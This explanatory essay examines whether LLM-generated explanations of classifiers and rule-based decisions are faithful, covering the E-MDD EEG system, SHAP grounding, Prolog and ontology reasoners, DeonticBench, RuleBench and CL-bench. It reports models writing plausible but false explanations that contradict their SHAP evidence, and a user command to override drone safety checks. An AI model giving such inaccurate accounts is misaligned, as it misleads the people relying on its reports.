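*E-MDD* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these parts in one system, so one can see exactly where the domain knowledge enters. The system predicts major depression from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

A classifier makes the prediction. The system cuts each recording into four-second segments, and a pretrained network converts each segment into 512 numbers that have no agreed medical meaning. The system adds 20 conventional EEG measures, such as the strength of brain waves in a given frequency band. A small neural network turns these 532 features into a probability of depression, and the system averages the probabilities over all of a person's segments. The system classified 14 of 17 test subjects correctly.

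Next, SHAP ranks the 512 unnamed numbers by their influence on the classifier. A doctor couldn't interpret "dimension 219", so Huang and colleagues looked for correlations between these numbers and eight familiar EEG measures in 35 people. They kept 20 pairs. Dimension 219, for example, has a correlation of 0.87 with theta waves, which are fairly slow brain waves.

The language model runs only after that. Its prompt contains the person's probability and risk level, up to three items of EEG evidence, and an instruction to use nothing else. The model writes a short four-part text covering the risk, the evidence, the mechanism and a conclusion. If the text breaks the rules on format or length, the system replaces it with a template filled with the same evidence.

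By this stage the classifier has already produced its result, and the language model can't change it. The language model's explanation is therefore post hoc by design, however much neurophysiology the prompt contains.

To test the value of their prompt, Huang and colleagues replaced it with a general-purpose one and kept the same language model. Their scores out of 100 fell sharply:

| Measure | Evidence-guided prompt | General prompt |
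|---|---|---|
| Overall "faithfulness" | 95.5 | 40.0 |
| Feature alignment | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| Mechanism traceability | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Compliance with the required format | 100.0 | 86.0 |

### What the "faithfulness" scores measure

Feature alignment scores whether the text refers to the important features that the system identified. Mechanism traceability scores whether a reader can trace the prediction to those features and then to the matching EEG measures. With the general prompt, the texts contained only the probability and the risk level. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to "explicitly providing biomarkers" and the pairs in the evidence-guided prompt, which implies that the general prompt left them out. If so, the language model could hardly have mentioned details such as the number 219.

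So the two zeros reflect missing reasons. A text without them is a poor explanation, but it doesn't misreport how the classifier works. The comparison shows that a language model can repeat evidence when it has some, and format its text to match.

Huang and colleagues define "biomarker alignment" as agreement with the "structured input evidence", so the score measures grounding. If a software fault put another patient's theta and alpha values in the prompt, the score would stay at 100 as long as the text copied them correctly. The score for the direction of the evidence also measures grounding and has the same weakness. One of the five components, decision alignment, compares the text with the classifier's verdict, but not with the reasons for that verdict.

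Another part of the study gives better evidence about the classifier. Huang and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking with one from occlusion, which hides a feature and measures the effect on the output. The two methods agreed on 19 of the 20 most important dimensions, which is a good reason to think SHAP found numbers the classifier really uses.

The step from those numbers to brain waves is much weaker because it relies on correlation. The weakest of the 20 pairs has a correlation of 0.43, so the EEG measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the number it is supposed to explain. One dimension is paired with theta waves, gamma waves and a difference in alpha waves between the two sides of the head, so it is unclear which of them, if any, the classifier responds to. The pairs also come from averages over the development group, so a pair that is important in general can be irrelevant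 to the patient whose report mentions it.

Huang and colleagues could have explained the classifier more directly through the 20 conventional measures among its inputs. They computed SHAP scores for those measures too, but built the explanations from the other 512 inputs. They also tested the classifier without the conventional measures, but didn't test it using only those measures. Someone persuaded by Rudin would want that test, because a simple model that used only familiar measures might not need a language model to explain it.

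Other researchers use "faithful" in the same way. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), an automatic checker compares a text with a list of SHAP scores and, if it finds no mismatch, reports that the text is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". That wording is accurate because it includes the table; "100% faithful" alone would seem to be a finding about the model that made the prediction.

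### How useful a grounded report is

Someone could accept all this and still defend E-MDD. If SHAP scores reflect something real about the classifier, a readable and accurate report of them is worth having, whether or not anyone calls it faithful. Most loan applicants can't use a SHAP score of +0.135, but they can understand that the length of the loan counted against them. In a test of the clinical system *NEURON* (2026), raw SHAP scores received a rating of 0.558 on criteria meant to reflect what people need from an explanation. Texts that a language model wrote from those scores received 0.807, and still covered features that carried 94% of the total SHAP weight.

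This defence is sound as long as the text reports the scores correctly, and that depends heavily on the language model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education from SHAP scores. They checked whether each text correctly said which of the most important features had helped the person's case and which had harmed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was right 71.2% of the time.

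Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because its stored knowledge associates short experience with a disadvantage. In another dataset, some students had no important features against them, and two of the models made one up, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. In these cases the models' stored knowledge overrode the evidence in the prompt, and the false explanations read more naturally than true ones would have. This system needs a test of grounding, because comparing its explanations with the SHAP scores can catch such errors.

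Even a perfectly accurate report repeats any errors in what it reports. For example, a text could accurately describe the two-feature model from Létoffé and colleagues and still leave the reader believing that the decisive feature had no influence.

The defence also requires the explanation to be based on a real attribution. E-MDD and the loan explanations meet this requirement, because a separate classifier made the decision and SHAP analysed it. In the metformin case, the language model makes the decision itself, and no one has measured what influenced that decision. The doctor can compare the explanation with the rule and the patient's eGFR, but not with any equivalent of the SHAP scores.

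## The case for rules that a program applies

Supporters of a third view agree with the sceptics that a rule in a prompt guarantees nothing about how a language model reached its answer. They would have an ordinary program apply the rule, and use the model to give the program facts or help write the rule.

Such a program is a symbolic reasoner. It applies formal rules to facts and can list every step it took. The metformin rule could be one line of Prolog, a programming language for logic:

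`contraindicated(Patient) :- egfr(Patient, Value), Value < 30.`

The symbol `:-` means "if". Given a patient with an eGFR of 25, the program looks up the value, tests whether 25 is less than 30, and outputs that metformin is contraindicated. The 30 can only have come from the rule, because the program contains nothing else about metformin. If the doctor changes the 30 to 20, the output changes. The list of steps records the computation itself, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The same would be true of a formula inferred from data, once a program computes with it.

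Patient records, though, are mostly prose, so something has to turn "kidney function has dropped to 25" into a fact the program can use.

### From text to verdict

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, give that job to a language model. An expert first writes an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things a task involves and the relations that can hold between them, and adds the rule that decides the task. The model then finds the relevant entities in the text and marks each assertion on the expert's list as true or false, with a short justification. Finally, a symbolic reasoner called Pellet applies the rule to the assertions.

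One of their tasks is to recognise hearsay, which US federal rules of evidence define as an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. The formal rule has five conditions:

*Statement(s) ∧ OutOfCourtStatement(s) ∧ hasAssertion(s, a) ∧ introducedForLegalIssue(s, l) ∧ provesTruthOfAssertion(s, l) → Hearsay(s)*

Here *s* is the statement, *a* is the claim it makes, *l* is the issue in dispute, and ∧ means "and".

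Suppose a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and this testimony is offered to prove that he was. The model should identify Susan's remark as the statement, and Tom's presence as both the claim and the disputed issue. It should mark the remark as made out of court, because Susan was talking to a friend, and as offered to prove that it is true. All five conditions then hold, and Pellet classifies the remark as hearsay. Now suppose Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary robbed the bank, and a lawyer offers this remark to prove that Arthur knew English. The remark is not offered to prove that Mary robbed the bank, so the last condition fails and the rule does not apply. A reader who disputes either result needs to check only five conditions.

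Sadowski and Chudziak tested 11 models on hearsay and two other tasks. In one, the models decided whether a scientific abstract describes using a method for a given purpose. In the other, they decided whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. The table gives average F1 scores over 94 cases per task.

| Approach | Hearsay | Method use | Trial eligibility | Average |
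|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with solved examples | 73.2 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.4 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| Model extracts, program decides | 75.9 | 88.9 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| Model extracts, model decides | 75.2 | 80.4 | 54.5 | 70.1 |

The last two rows use the same instructions for extraction and differ only in the final step. Letting the model decide lowered the average score by almost ten points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on the method task fell from 94.4 to 49.3, even though the rule had only four conditions. A model can evidently list the relevant facts and still fail to draw the conclusion that follows from them.

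The large gap on trial eligibility is weaker evidence for using a program than it seems. The result there depends on the model's assertion about whether the claim follows from the criteria, which is nearly the verdict itself. Pellet just passes that judgement on, so the gap mainly shows that a second call to the model made its first answer worse. On hearsay, where the hard part is working out why someone is offering a statement, the program made almost no difference.

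The program found 85% of the positive cases, compared with 69% for the prompt with solved examples, but it also raised more false alarms. Plain accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.0%.

### Translating the law into a program

In that study, people wrote the formal rules. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), language models write them. The benchmark contains 6,232 questions about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model receives the relevant rules in ordinary language along with the case, and translates both into a Prolog program, which a computer then runs. In one baggage question, a business-class passenger checks four heavy bags and pays no basic fee for two of them. The reference program works out the total cost for every possible choice of those two bags and keeps the lowest, $1,166 including the ticket.

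Dou and colleagues report scores on a subset of hard cases. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, as accuracy for the two calculation tasks and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers) for the others:

| Task | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Baggage fees | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Tax, true or false | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
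| Immigration appeals | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Housing law | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |

Writing a program helped greatly with baggage fees, but only if the prompt included solved examples, and it seemed to hurt on true-or-false tax questions. Most of these figures have margins of error of ten points or more. The best of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored only 45.8% on tax calculations.

Dou and colleagues chose the hard cases in a way that puts Prolog at a disadvantage. They had o3 and two other models write programs for every question, and a question could enter the subset only if at least one of those programs failed. They did not filter questions by whether direct answers failed. This selection probably explains why o3's programs scored well below the roughly 50 that guessing would achieve on the true-or-false tax questions. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably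 do better.

The errors are more informative than the scores. Dou and colleagues took the cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on every attempt and compared the models' programs with the reference programs. In housing law, over 93% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as a mistaken filing status. In baggage cases, 75% to 100% of the failures were numerical errors. Prolog does arithmetic correctly, so the mistakes were in the calculations the models wrote. In immigration cases, the failures were mostly due to wrong rules and programming bugs.

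Some of these failures are easy to notice because the program doesn't run. Models failed to give a usable answer more often when they wrote Prolog than when they answered directly, but their direct answers were more often wrong. Many programs ran without error but produced a wrong answer, and each of those answers comes with a complete list of valid steps.

### A rulebook that a language model applies

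Formal languages suit tax brackets better than hospital notes. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules in English but combines them formally. Its method, SPO4SOP, starts with no rules and learns a rulebook from labelled documents. When a rule applies to a document but gives it the wrong label, a language model proposes exceptions to that rule. When no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the model writes a new rule. A search then selects up to eight rules that work well together on other documents.

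One rule, learned from discharge summaries, predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if the disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. It makes an exception for stable patients who have not begun treatment. When there are two possible labels, the rules combine like this:

*f(x) = max(R₁(x), R₂(x), …, R_K(x))*

A document gets the default label unless at least one rule in the rulebook fires on it. Compared with step-by-step prompting without rules, the rulebook raised macro-F1 from 0.517 to 0.597 for hospital readmissions and from 0.743 to 0.790 for questions about contracts. It didn't significantly improve the score on a third task, predicting from its reviews whether a scientific paper would be accepted.

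A program executes the formula, and anyone with the stored results can calculate what it would output without a given rule. But GPT-4.1 mini determines whether a document meets each rule's condition. It reads one rule and one document at a time, so the other rules can't affect its judgement, though its stored knowledge can. It might label a patient's cancer "unstable" because the patient seems likely to return for some other reason.

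This problem is worse in the contracts task, which has three labels. The prompt tells the model to choose a label itself first, and then to report that a rule applies only if the rule's label matches its choice. A rule can therefore "fire" because it agrees with an answer the model reached without it. The program executes only the last step, which combines the model's judgements, so it would be misleading to say that it executes such a rule.

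Later stages of the system weaken the link further. Zhou and colleagues gave the rulebook to a large model, told it not to cite the rules, and trained a small model on its reasoning. The small model classifies documents without access to the rulebook. It scored higher than the rulebook on all three tasks after further training, and it gave the same label as the rulebook on 85% to 90% of documents. Zhou and colleagues present the rulebook as a global explanation of the system. For the small model, the rulebook is closer to what Rudin calls a summary of predictions, and a reader can't tell from it which 10% to 15% of the small model's labels will differ.

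### Graph rules with and without a language model

A study of computer faults shows how much a language model can improve or worsen the results of rules that already work. In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Iterative Reasoning Framework for Accurate and Traceable Fault Diagnosis*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused eight kinds of fault in a test system built around the Redis database. They recorded 18 measurements, such as processor load and response time. They used the training records to build a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links each fault to its symptoms and to the range of values each measurement takes when that fault occurs.

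A program that used only the graph's rules correctly diagnosed 62 of 68 test cases (91.18%). Three conventional machine-learning methods scored between 85% and 90%.

In the full system, a language model proposes a fault, and the program rejects it if the measurements fall outside the expected ranges. If the fault passes, the model writes a causal chain from the fault to its symptoms and corrects the chain against the graph. The program then scores how well the predicted symptoms match the observed ones. The system got all 68 cases right with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and 67 with GPT-3.5, which is 7 to 9 percentage points better than the rules alone. With the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, it got 55 right (80.88%), seven fewer than the rules alone.

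The scoring formula is public, so readers can see how much influence the language model keeps. A proposed fault starts with 0.45 points and needs 0.60 to pass. It gains 0.20 for each matching symptom, and loses 0.40 for each conflicting one and 0.025 for each missing one. It also gains 0.20 if the model's initial confidence in it was at least 90%. A further penalty of 0.30 and bonus of 0.23 help to separate two faults that look alike. When neither applies, a fault with two matches and one conflict scores 0.45 and fails, but it scores 0.65 and passes if the model was confident from the start. Nobody can trace where that confidence came from, even though the program adds the numbers correctly. If no fault passes after five rounds, the system returns the one the model was most confident in.

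An operator would therefore get an equally detailed trace from the version that scored 100% and from the one that did worse than the rules alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the rules as a fallback for when the model is unreliable. They tested one system with eight known faults, one at a time, and did not measure whether the traces help operators.

### Auditing the translation

The main objection to this approach is that it only moves the opaque step. A person or a language model still has to read the text and write the formal rules, and when a model does so, its reasons are as hidden as before. Suppose a patient's notes give an eGFR of 48 from last year and 25 from last week, and the model extracts the 48. The program will correctly find that 48 is not below 30, and its trace will show no error. If the model extracts no value, the rule can't fire, and a program that treats whatever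 it can't prove as false will report no contraindication.

Sadowski and Chudziak tried a safeguard that might reduce such silent failures. When they had the model also judge the opposite of an assertion, for instance that a statement was made in court, average F1 fell by five points.

Rules can go wrong in the same way. In a sample immigration case from *DeonticBench*, a guarantor posted a bond promising that a foreign national would appear when the government asked, but the person did not appear. The guarantor argued that the original notice was invalid because it gave no time or place for the hearing. The reference program contains a rule that such a defect is no defence. The rule's only conditions are that the notice had the defect, that the guarantor cited a particular court case, and that the guarantor claimed the notice was invalid, so the program rejects the argument just because the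 guarantor made it. Dou and colleagues had o3 write the reference programs and kept those whose output matched the known outcome, but this filter can't remove a program that has the right answer and a bad rule. They also had experts check a sample.

Supporters can reply that this example helps their case, because a lawyer who reads the three conditions can see what is wrong with them without knowing how o3 works. Similarly, a nurse can check an extracted fact, such as a latest eGFR of 25, against the notes. The formal record also keeps facts and rules apart, which allowed Dou and colleagues to sort the failures by cause.

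A hospital or tax office can also have experts check the rules once and then apply them to every case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system in which tax rules were translated into logic programs in advance and the model was given relevant examples of cases in formal language. This greatly improved performance and brought the estimated cost of errors well below the real-world average.

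The reply is convincing for laboratory values and filing statuses, but weaker for an assertion such as *provesTruthOfAssertion*, which a reviewer can check only by making the legal judgement again. The record at least shows which judgement to repeat. Sadowski and Chudziak expect reviewers to use the record to find the step that failed, but they did not test how often reviewers succeed.

### The cost in coverage and flexibility

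Some decisions don't follow from any rule that experts could write down. When Sadowski and Chudziak used their method to diagnose respiratory infections from symptoms, it scored an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for a prompt with solved examples. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms fitted several diseases, and choosing between them depended on how often each combination occurs. Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that the method suits only tasks where a logical rule fully determines the answer and a model can find the rule's conditions in the text.

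One way around this is to use rules where they work and a conventional model elsewhere. In *MoRE-LLM*, Koebler, Thon and Buettner (2025) had GPT-4 revise rules during training. In a rule for predicting diabetes, for example, it lowered the body-mass threshold from 35.3 to 30, the usual definition of obesity. After training, a program applies the rules without GPT-4, and a small neural network sends each case either to the rules or to a second, opaque network. Across three datasets and two versions of the system, the revised rules could classify 49% to 79% of cases, but the system used them for only 12% to 41%. The opaque network classified the rest, because using the rules more often would have reduced accuracy too much. Even when a rule classified a case, a neural network had usually sent the case to the rules.

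Formal rules also take work to write and maintain. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a tax solver whose code grew from 14,114 lines for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025.

A program also can't supply a rule that its author forgot. The doctor's line of Prolog does not flag starting metformin at an eGFR of 40, because it omits the FDA's advice against starting the drug between 30 and 45. A language model with the same incomplete rule in its prompt might add the missing advice from stored knowledge. That would be better for the patient, but the answer would then depend on knowledge the doctor never stated.

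## Whether changing the stated rule changes the answer

Changing the eGFR threshold from 30 to 20 in the Prolog version of the metformin rule will change the verdict for a patient with an eGFR of 25. With a language model, the same edit might not change the answer, so someone has to run both versions of the prompt and compare the results. Anyone with a chat window can do this by deleting a rule, rewording it, or replacing it with one that dictates a different answer. Researchers can also measure a rule's influence inside the model, but they need access to its parameters.

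### Removing the rule

If the doctor deletes the metformin rule but leaves the patient's eGFR in the prompt, the model will probably still advise against the drug, as the sceptics expect. But this wouldn't show that the rule had no influence on the original answer. The rule and the model's stored knowledge may each be enough to produce a "no", so the answer could stay the same without the rule even if the model had relied on it before.

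If deleting the rule did change the answer, the doctor would learn more, though still not exactly what the rule had contributed. The deleted sentence gave a limit, but it also indicated that kidney function was relevant. The answer could depend on that hint even if the model didn't use the number 30.

Engineers often run the removal test on a whole dataset and report the change in accuracy. This is an ablation, a test that removes one component of a system and measures what changes. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KG-SR-LLM*, ran one on a system that diagnoses faults in bearings, the rings of rolling balls that let a shaft turn smoothly. They trained a small language model on vibration measurements from 11 public datasets. Its prompt gave the bearing's dimensions, its speed and load, and four frequencies that engineers associate with particular faults. One of these is the rate at which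 balls pass a fixed point on the outer ring:

*f = (n · f_r / 2) · (1 − (d / D) · cos α)*

Here *n* is the number of balls, *f_r* the rotation speed, *d* the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the circle the balls travel around, and *α* the angle at which they touch the rings. A crack in the outer ring produces a knock each time a ball passes it, so a vibration peak at this frequency is a reason to suspect the outer ring.

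The model's average accuracy was 98.36% with this knowledge and 97.50% with a generic instruction in its place. The largest fall on any dataset was from 94.84% to 90.65%, and the smallest was 0.03 percentage points. Given those averages, the model must have been right both times in at least 95.86% of cases (98.36 + 97.50 − 100), so nearly all its answers stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless regard the falls in accuracy as confirmation that domain knowledge makes an important contribution.

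The other cases don't show that the model reasoned like an engineer either. It received each vibration as 26 summary statistics, such as the maximum and the average. None of them gives the vibration's strength at a chosen frequency, so the model couldn't look for a peak at the outer-ring frequency. The full prompt also named the dataset and listed its fault types. If the generic instruction left that list out, some of the gain may have come from having fewer answers to choose from. The output is only the name of a fault, so a reader can't tell how the model chose it.

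Ronando and Inoue (2025), in *Few-Shot Optimization for Sensor Data Using Large Language Models*, found a larger effect. They used GPT-4o mini to detect fatigue in runners from a motion sensor worn on the lower back. The prompt contained two solved examples and some numerical rules, one of which treated strong movement in the last two-thirds of a stride as a sign of fatigue. In one setting, removing the rules lowered macro-F1 by about 8 points. Other settings gave quite different results for the same runner:

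| How the system chose the two examples | Change in macro-F1 without the rules |
|---|---|
| At random | −14.6 |
| The most similar measurements | +0.9 |
| The model ranked the 5 most similar | −8.1 |
| The model ranked the 10 most similar | −2.1 |

All four figures come from one of the study's 19 runners. In the last two settings the model also used the rules to rank the examples, so the score may have fallen because the examples got worse. The output is again a single word, "fatigue" or "non-fatigue", so it contains no inference to interpret.

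Neither ablation could have settled whether the knowledge made the model more interpretable, because both measured accuracy, and a model can score equally well by applying a rule or by recalling it. A rise in accuracy shows that the added text helped, but it may have helped as a hint, a list of options or a way of picking examples.

### Rewording the rule

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to an edit's meaning. Fouilhé and colleagues found that irrelevant prose about plant cells changed how often a model repeated a false statement. A tester therefore needs to know how often a change in wording alone changes the answer.

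In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much this control can matter. They gave DeepSeek-R1 919 patient descriptions from medical exam questions, then changed each description and asked again. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the model was especially sensitive to gender, although the first rate alone would look like evidence of gender bias.

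Yang and colleagues explain that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment. Replacing "male" with "female" changes both a fact about the patient and the wording of the prompt, and either change may affect the model's answer. Changing the 30 in the metformin rule to 20 has the same problem.

The rewording also has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers to a question about whether a patient could manage at home, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. A fair control for changing one number in the metformin rule would be an equally small edit, such as replacing "when eGFR is below 30" with "if eGFR is below 30". Rewriting the whole prompt would make the control too noisy and could hide a real effect of the rule.

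Running the same prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for a paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how models react to a patient's gender and style of writing. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than the model's random variation, but 12 of those effects disappeared when they used paraphrases as the control. In their main analysis, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for the smaller of two models and for one kind of edit, which added exclamations and words like "really".

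Another test checked whether this strict control could still detect an effect when one was expected. It swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a strong effect. A null result is less certain, because paraphrasing a clinical note may slightly alter its meaning, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

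Counting changed answers can also miss an edit's influence. If an edit lowers the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model will usually still answer "no". In a test with short professional biographies, Yang and colleagues found that making the subject female consistently moved Qwen3-32B's scores away from "professor" and towards "nurse". Yet the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrasing. In the metformin case, the model's probabilities might show that deleting the rule weakened a "no" without reversing it, but some commercial models don't provide them.

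### Replacing the rule

A counterfactual rule is one that a tester has altered so that it leads to a different answer. In the metformin prompt, the doctor could lower the limit from 30 to 20 and leave the patient's eGFR at 25. The stated limit would then no longer rule out the drug, although the limit stored in the model still would. An answer of "yes, because 25 is above 20" would be good evidence that the model had used the number in the prompt, while "no" would suggest that it had relied on stored knowledge instead.

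The "no" is harder to interpret than the "yes". A rule against metformin below an eGFR of 20 doesn't require prescribing it above 20, so a model that refuses hasn't broken the rule. The doctor can remove this ambiguity by writing "give metformin unless eGFR is below 20". Even then, the model might refuse for the patient's safety because the new limit is more permissive than the official one. The prompt would then have influenced the model in a way the answer doesn't show, and many doctors would welcome the refusal.

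A stricter rule avoids both difficulties. If the limit is 60 and the patient's eGFR is 50, the stated rule forbids metformin, but the public guidance allows it. A model that still recommends the drug has not followed the rule, and caution can't explain why. Testing both stricter and looser limits helps to distinguish a model that ignores stated limits from one that departs only from dangerous ones.

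A single patient proves little, since one answer could change by chance. For a set of patients, the doctor can calculate a rule-dependence rate:

*D = C − W*

*C* is the share of answers that switch to the one the counterfactual rule implies. *W* is the share that switch to that same answer when the doctor only rewords the original rule. Subtracting *W* from *C* removes the changes that would probably have happened after any small edit.

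Imagine 200 patients with eGFR values from 20 to 29. With the original rule, the model advises against metformin for all of them. The doctor then tries each edit in turn, with these invented results:

| Edit | Answers that switch from "no" to "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | 6 | 3% |
| Reword it and keep the limit of 30 | 10 | 5% |
| Lower the limit to 20 | 130 | 65% |

The rule-dependence rate is 65% − 5% = 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the doctor had only deleted the rule, the 3% would have seemed to prove the rule irrelevant. The same subtraction for the gender swap in DeepSeek-R1 gives 0.8 points.

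A rate of 60% describes how the model behaves when the prompt and its stored knowledge disagree. A hospital could use it to estimate how often the model would apply a local limit that differs from the public one. When the prompt and stored knowledge agree, as they usually do in practice, the model may still answer from memory, so the rate can't identify which of the original refusals came from the rule. It also doesn't mean that the rule contributed 60% of each answer.

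### Early results with counterfactual rules

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, introduced RuleBench, an early large test of this kind. They took questions that each had one applicable rule, then replaced the rule's conclusion with a randomly chosen wrong answer. A model that followed the altered rule would give that wrong answer and score a point for it. The questions covered criminal charges under Chinese law, categories of harmful text, family relationships and common sense. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the rule, first with the true rule and then with the altered one:

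| Model | Criminal charges | Harmful text | Family relationships | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 → 97 | 100 → 8 | 81 → 38 | 89 → 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 → 99 | 100 → 13 | 83 → 79 | 99 → 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 95 → 99 | 97 → 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 88 | 91 → 62 | 50 → 26 | 97 → 34 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that rules help partly because they activate stored knowledge. The drops in accuracy when the stated rule is false support this, but they vary so much that no single figure describes how closely a model follows rules. GPT-4o almost always followed a false rule about which crime a defendant had committed, and almost never followed one about which category a harmful text belonged to. With false rules, Mistral 7B did better than GPT-4o on harmful text and much worse on common sense.

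The result for harmful text is especially hard to explain by stored knowledge alone, because GPT-4o's score with the altered rule rose from 8% to 68% when Sun and colleagues added two irrelevant rules to the prompt. The scoring method may also partly explain the result. It used the last category mentioned in the answer, so a model that applied the false rule and then noted the real category would have failed. It also discarded answers that contained words like "sorry" or "cannot".

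RuleBench had no control that reworded the rule without changing its meaning. This matters less than it would in a yes-or-no test, where a small edit can easily turn "no" into "yes", because a small edit is unlikely to lead a model to the specific wrong criminal charge that a tester picked at random.

When the prompt contained several rules, Sun and colleagues distinguished triggering errors, where the model picks a rule that doesn't apply, from execution errors, where it picks the right rule but draws the wrong conclusion. Triggering errors were more likely when a rule had complicated conditions, such as a long chain of relatives, and execution errors when the conditions were simple but the conclusion was strange. The altered metformin rule has simple conditions and a strange conclusion, so a model can easily identify that it applies and may still not follow it.

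### Combining a stated premise with stored knowledge

The metformin test requires the model to replace one number with another, but a rule is often useful only when combined with facts it doesn't mention. In *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o a premise to accept, then asked it about causes and effects. In one prompt, they stated that excessive rain causes deserts to expand and asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. To answer "yes", the model had to set aside what it had learned about rain while still using what it had learned about deserts.

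With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o was right more than 95% of the time when the premise agreed with its stored knowledge. When the premise added something new, such as the claim that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was about 80%. When the premise contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Some of these questions are hard to interpret even for a person who accepts the premise, so ambiguity may explain part of the drop.

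Training the model on 160 examples of such reasoning raised accuracy on the contradictory premises to about 75%. But when Yamin and colleagues used the same approach to train a small model on an artificial set of facts, it learned to apply the new premise even to unrelated questions. Such a model would do very well on a test that only changed relevant rules, so a tester should also change a rule that doesn't apply to the case, such as the dose limit for a drug the patient isn't taking, and check that the answer stays the same.

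### Rules that a model cannot have learned

Testers can avoid the conflict by using rules that are new to the model. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *DeonticBench*) uses 500 sets of material that experts wrote for this purpose. Some are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, while others alter real material or come from obscure and recent sources. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks. The removal test is informative here because the model's stored knowledge was almost never enough. But the test can't isolate the effect of the rules, because the deleted material also contained facts that the tasks depended on.

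With the material in the prompt, ten models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The scoring was very strict, so these low figures are weaker evidence against stated knowledge than they seem. Each task had an average of 16.6 criteria, and a model had to meet them all. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about 25% of the tasks.

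In one case, a model followed only part of the manual in its prompt. The manual described a fictional drone delivery system, and a user demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a command to override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual listed no such command. It then wrote an alternative plan that left out the required step of requesting airspace, and met two of the four criteria. The manual affected the answer, but someone who saw the correct refusal might have assumed that the rest of the plan followed the manual too.

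Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and many fit more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misused it in 62%. The better models ignored material less often, but misuse was about equally common in all ten models. A rule-dependence rate would not distinguish these problems, since in both cases the model would not reach the answer the rule dictates. Improving how a system handles the material may not fix them quickly. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over putting all the material in the prompt.

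Models also have trouble combining rules. Xu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models*, generated 32,000 questions from 1,000 expert-approved rules for responding to emergencies. Models could be reliable at remembering rules and applying one at a time, but they scored no more than 5.4 out of 10 when a question needed several. A new training and search method raised this to 7.7. Because the rules were real, the scores don't separate knowledge stated in a prompt from knowledge the model already had. But they suggest that a high rule-dependence rate for one metformin rule is weak evidence of how a model would handle a whole hospital protocol.

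### When the stated rule prevails

Other experiments suggest that models reason from what the prompt gives them. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, short arguments meant to draw a conclusion from two premises. A valid syllogism can have an absurd conclusion, so the test can separate logic from belief. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, while five others scored below 70%. The best models' verdicts matched the believability of the content about as often as chance would predict, so they were not simply approving whatever sounded true.

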